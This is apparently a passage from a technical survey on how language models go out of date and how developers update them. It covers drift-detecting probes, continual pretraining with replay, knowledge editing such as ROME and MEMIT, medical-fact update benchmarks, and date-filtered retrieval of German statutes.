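Both examples come from Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They define a fact φ as drifted for a model θ when

a\*(φ, τ_θ) ≠ a\*(φ, t_now)

Here a\*(φ, *t*) is the right answer at time *t*, τ_θ is the model's cutoff, and t_now is the date of the check, 27 April 2026. Whether a fact has drifted depends on the model's cutoff. LeBron James's scoring record, for example, has drifted for any model with a cutoff before February 2023.

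The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies, and put them to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They use "stale recall" only for answers that were already out of date at a model's cutoff, and count answers that went out of date later separately. If both count as stale recall, the six models gave 850 stale answers and 2,139 confabulations about facts that had changed. At least for models this small, a warning that information may be old would cover only a minority of the errors on such facts.

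### A probe for drifted facts

To see whether a model's activations differ when a fact has drifted, Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. It computes

ŷ = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations at the start of the model's answer and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets **w** and *b* so that ŷ is high for drifted facts and low for others. The researchers tested each probe on facts it hadn't trained on. They also used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because a probe could otherwise do well just by detecting a late year in the question.

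They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that hasn't drifted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on probes for truth and uncertainty, averaged 0.49 to 0.57. A separate probe distinguished stale recall, in the researchers' narrower sense, from confabulation with an AUROC of at least 0.89 on every model.

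A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date, partly because the model can recall an old fact as readily as a current one. On average, 31% of the stale answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

But the comparison also puts confidence at a disadvantage, because low confidence is supposed to signal any kind of error, and these models often got facts wrong that hadn't changed. In the full question set, Llama 2 correctly answered only 279 (about 14%) of the 2,020 usable questions whose correct holder had taken over before its cutoff. A perfect detector of wrong answers would rank a drifted case above those 14% and tie it with the other 86%, so its AUROC for drift would be 0.14 + 0.86/2 = 0.57. The low scores therefore show that confidence can't separate drifted facts from other errors, but they don't show that it is useless as a warning.

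### Changes the model never saw

A model whose training data end in September 2022 can't have learned the result of an election held that November, unless later text slipped into the data. To detect from the model's activations that the governor has changed, the probe must be using something that was already present at the cutoff and that tends to go with later change.

The model has several such clues. Football clubs replace their coaches more often than companies change owners. Some office-holders are near the end of a term. By September 2022, the press had reported that Wolf couldn't run again and that Shapiro was a candidate. The year in the question is also a clue, since a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. Using only years after the cutoff weakens that clue but doesn't remove it.

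Elbadry and colleagues' own experiments suggest an explanation of this kind. When they pushed the models' activations along a direction that separates stale answers from correct ones, the stale name became less likely and the current holder's name usually became somewhat more likely. The same push on questions that the models had answered correctly made the names of past holders more likely in three of five models. They concluded that the direction encodes "holder competition", meaning how strongly other names compete with the answer during recall, rather than staleness. Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2, so that model apparently makes little use of it.

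Their main evidence that the probe reflects what a particular model knows comes from comparing models with different cutoffs. They selected facts that changed between the two cutoffs, asked both models the same questions, and scored each model with its own probe. Across 12 pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher between 97.5% and 99.8% of the time.

Asking both models identical questions does not rule out the simpler explanations, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. A probe that had only learned which years are late for its model could produce much the same result. The comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 also used 985 questions, but the fifth of facts held out for testing should yield only about 700. Unless the researchers retrained the probes for this experiment, some of those facts must have been in the training set.

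The probe could also produce this result by detecting facts that were due to change. The earlier model's training data described an office-holder who was about to leave, while the later model's described a successor who had just arrived. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the probe on incumbents who faced close elections shortly after a model's cutoff. If the probe detects only that a change was likely, it should give similar scores to winners and losers.

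A probe that detects likely turnover would still be useful, because it could trigger a warning or a web search when someone asks about a coach or a governor near the end of a term. It would probably not have helped with the question about Maduro, because little in text from 2024 suggested that US forces would remove him.

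## Ways of updating a model and what each achieves

Developers have four main ways to give a model current facts when its own are probably out of date. They can retrain, building a new model from scratch on old and new text together. They can also continue pretraining the existing model on newer text, edit selected facts in its weights, or leave the weights alone and retrieve current documents when someone asks a question.

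| Method | What changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights, from scratch | Training on the old text again | The model ages until the next retraining |
| Continual pretraining | The existing model's weights | Training on new text, plus some old text | Forgetting |
| Knowledge editing | A few selected weights | A small calculation per fact | Damage to other facts |
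| Retrieval | Only the input | A search and a longer input per question | No search, or the wrong document |

### Retraining and continual pretraining

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared continual training with training from scratch. They trained one model with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart. Training the seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. Continual training used 440 billion, and so took 2.6 times less computation.

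A model that trains only on the newest month forgets the older ones, so Li and colleagues mixed in old text, a technique called replay. If the budget for month *t* is *B* tokens, new text gets α*B* and each earlier month gets

(1 − α)*B* / (*t* − 1)

With α = 1/2 and 100 earlier months, the new month gets half the budget and each earlier month gets 0.5%. The monthly budget was about 2.9 billion tokens, so each earlier month supplied about 15 million. If all 101 months had equal shares, the new month would get only about 1%.

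The next table gives the model's loss minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the "smaller steps" version also reduced it from month to month.

| Method | Older months | Month just added | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
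| Half replay, smaller steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Li and colleagues found that models updated with half replayed data and smaller steps did nearly as well as retrained models on text from older months, and better on text from newer months. The advantage on newer text is unsurprising, because the retrained models were up to two years out of date when tested on it.

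The saving applies only if the developer wants an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. A developer who needed only the July 2024 model could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half of what the continual run used. A continual run limited to 220 billion tokens did worse than the retrained series on all three measures.

Replay also helped on some subjects and hurt on others. It improved predictions on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library dating from 1995, because the early crawls contained much of the useful text. It worsened predictions on the programming site Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. For PyTorch, replay used part of the training on pages written before the library existed. Replay made almost no difference on the names in Wikipedia passages that had changed, the test closest to updating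 facts. No continual method beat retraining on every test.

### Replay without the old data, and only when needed

A company that builds on someone else's model usually doesn't have the original training text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used text generated by the model itself instead. They kept a frozen copy of the model, sampled text from it, and then trained the model to minimize

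L = L(new) + λ L(replay)

L(new) is the loss on the new material. In the version that worked best, L(replay) measures how far the model's predictions on the sampled text have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the weight of L(replay).

In one experiment, a chat version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights was taught Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages much like pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract. A penalty computed on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

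The method is limited when a small model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Models with spare capacity didn't show this trade-off, but none of the models in the study had more than about 1 billion weights.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the amount of replay vary during training. The method scores each new passage by how much the model still has to learn from it, using a specialist model as the reference. It scores each old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. At every step, the model trains on the highest-scoring half of a mixed pool. Old passages start with a score of zero, so training begins almost entirely with new text. By the end, replay had risen to between 19% and 32% of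 the training text.

On a 12-billion-parameter model adapted to legal text, the method cut forgetting by 43% compared with a constant 10% replay, for the same progress on the legal text. It needs the specialist model and extra computation for scoring, but a small model can select batches for a larger one. Batches chosen with a 4-billion-parameter model also worked for one with 35 billion.

Both methods treat a rise in loss on old text as damage, which is a problem when the aim is to replace facts. A model that has learned that LeBron James holds the NBA scoring record should assign a lower probability to an old page naming Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and replaying such pages would push it back towards the old answer. Neither study tested this, since both taught models new languages, subjects and skills rather than newer facts.

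Continued training can also weaken safety training, which already carries over unevenly to new settings.

### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model without changing anything else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored the model's original activations one at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations at the end of the name made the correct answer much more likely again.

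Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers *k*, the key, represents the subject, and *Wk* gives the value, which carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works in three steps:

1. It computes the key k₁ by averaging the model's activations over short texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. It searches for a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Paris".
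3. It changes *W* so that k₁ now produces v₁:

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

The matrix *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps to keep the change away from other facts. The formula also shows how side effects arise. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a fraction *r* of the full change v₁ − Wk₁, where

r = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

*r* is 1 for the Space Needle itself. It should be close to 0 for everything else, but it is rarely exactly 0, and thousands of small disturbances can add up.

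*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a successor to ROME that calculates the changes for a batch of facts together and spreads them over several layers. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly for 96.7% of the new facts, and for 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it answered correctly for only 21.0% of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

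But news arrives over time rather than in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT one fact at a time and found that the edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts. MEMIT still retained its earlier edits better than ROME, which lost almost three times as many.

### Damage to other facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of damage in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), using a set of 432,562 linked facts. They taught four open models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then retested each model on questions it had previously answered correctly about facts up to five links away. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, rather than ROME or MEMIT.

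For Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the correct answers one link away and 75% of those five links away became wrong. Popular facts, meaning those whose answer also appears in many other facts, were affected most. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a few popular facts reduced the average share of answers that became wrong from 80% to 68%. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen facts reduced it only to 75%.

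The finding about popular facts seems better supported than the idea that errors travel along links. The damage hardly fades over five links, which looks more like general damage to the model. In a further test on a standard set of 100 edits, 90% of Qwen's correct answers became wrong, even though the questions shared no people, places or things with the edits. The rate varied widely, and was only 9% for Gemma 4 on another set of edits. False facts may also do more harm than real updates, because models have seen much text that contradicts them.

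### Recalling a new fact and using it

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 updating methods on five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers added new facts in 48 weekly batches. These facts were 283 comparisons of cancer treatments published from 2025 onward. A typical one is that one drug combination works less well than another for a given cancer at a given stage.

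Five prompts tested each fact: the original question, a paraphrase, the original with the two treatments swapped, a request for an open-ended comparison, and a request for treatment advice that didn't mention a comparison. GPT-4o graded the open answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two clinicians on a sample of 100.

The table shows the average change in score across the models, in percentage points. GRACE and MEMOIR are editing methods that store updates in an added memory.

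| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Swapped | Open comparison | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Further training (3 methods) | +49 | +36 | +19 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Keyword retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Right abstract supplied | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

The table's figures for further training are the averages from Thede and colleagues' main results. Their figures for individual models average somewhat higher (+59, +47 and +24), but the gains shrink in the same way.

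Most methods improved recall, but only MEMOIR and the training methods kept a large gain on paraphrases. GRACE seems to work like a list of stored questions, helping only when someone asks one in nearly the same words. Swapping the treatments reduced the gains further, and no method meaningfully improved the open comparisons or the advice. Those tasks weren't impossible for the models, since scores rose on all five tests when the researchers put the abstract of the right study into the input (last row).

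Gains on earlier updates also faded as new batches arrived. MEMOIR initially gained nearly 50 points but then lost about 30 of them, and the training methods typically lost 20 to 30. SEEKR, a training method that uses replay, kept the largest gain, about 30 points above the starting level.

Side effects differed even more. MEMIT reduced the models' general competence by about 36% and AlphaEdit, a related editing method, reduced it by 79%, while the training methods reduced it by 3.5% to 5.3%. The training methods also left neighbouring medical facts almost unchanged in four of the five models, but the fifth, a medical version of Llama, lost 21 to 31 points on those facts.

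Retrieval did no such damage because it doesn't change the weights, but it often failed to find the right study. Keyword search returned the right study in its top three results 40% of the time for the original question, and never for the advice questions, which didn't name the treatments.

### What larger models might do

MedKIT leaves open whether larger models would make better use of what they learn. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, give some reason to expect that they would. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B and put each new fact in a short background story. If the fact was that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's, a training question might ask for the slogan of the company he leads. One copy of the model answered with the story in its input, and a second copy learned to give the same answers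 without it.

On realistic updates, such as new chief executives, Qwen3-32B then correctly answered 99% of questions that combined two or three new facts, compared with 19% after MEMIT. So MEMIT still did poorly with a larger model, and the training method clearly mattered. But even ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions gave over 80% accuracy on questions that used a new fact as one step, whereas in MedKIT further training barely improved open reasoning.

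Model size may explain part of that difference, but the tasks also differ. Connecting a chief executive to a company's slogan is easier than turning a trial result into treatment advice. Running MedKIT's tests on larger models, and including Gao and colleagues' method in the comparison, would help separate the effect of model size from that of the task. Neither study updated the weights of a leading commercial model.

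Gao and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning can undo an update. On invented facts such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", a model trained only on final answers scored 89% when it answered directly but 44% when it reasoned step by step. In one case the model stated the new fact in its reasoning, labelled it fictional and went back to the old one. Training on written reasoning as well as answers raised the score to 83%. The problem was much smaller for real updates than for invented ones.

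### Retrieval and the version in force

With retrieval, a developer only has to add a document to a collection to update the system. But the system has to search every time, and as the Maduro case showed, a chatbot may not start a search. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps old patterns of behavior. For example, the year its answers imply hardly changes when the prompt includes a date.

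The newest document may also be the wrong one. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 312 questions about German statutes with the help of a language model, and legal experts checked them. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction in an email sent in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter in January 2025.

In another case, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available. The order is unlawful because police only gained the power to give it themselves that August. A model that applies the current law gets this wrong, even though its knowledge is up to date.

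Prior and colleagues' remedy takes the date from the question, removes every version of the law that was not in force on that date, and only then searches for relevant provisions. They tried two search methods. The table shows how often each model reached a fully correct outcome, with a range where the two methods gave different results.

| Question type and model | No documents | Web search | Date-filtered law |
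|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after the cutoff | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older version applies | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The remedy worked well for four of the five models but only modestly for DeepSeek. It also helped on questions that required several provisions at once, raising Opus 4.5's score from 26% to between 74% and 79%. Removing the date filter substantially lowered accuracy on a subset of questions, so the gain didn't come just from having statutes to read. Web search was less reliable, and on questions about older law it did noticeably better when the events were recent.

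The outcome scores overstate how well the models did, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right on recently changed law, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. With the date filter, its reasoning was fully correct on 46% to 50% of the questions. The models were also instructed to say when they had too little information. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 never did so on these 115 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times.

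Date-filtered retrieval worked far better here than retrieval did in MedKIT, probably in part because the system first chose a single statute and a date, which left few candidates. MedKIT's search had to find one trial among thousands of similar ones. The models here were also much more capable.

The remedy needs every past version of the law and a date to filter by. Prior and colleagues put a date in each question, and their system found the date by simple pattern matching. A tenant who writes only "my landlord rejected my email" gives no date, so the system would have to ask when that happened.
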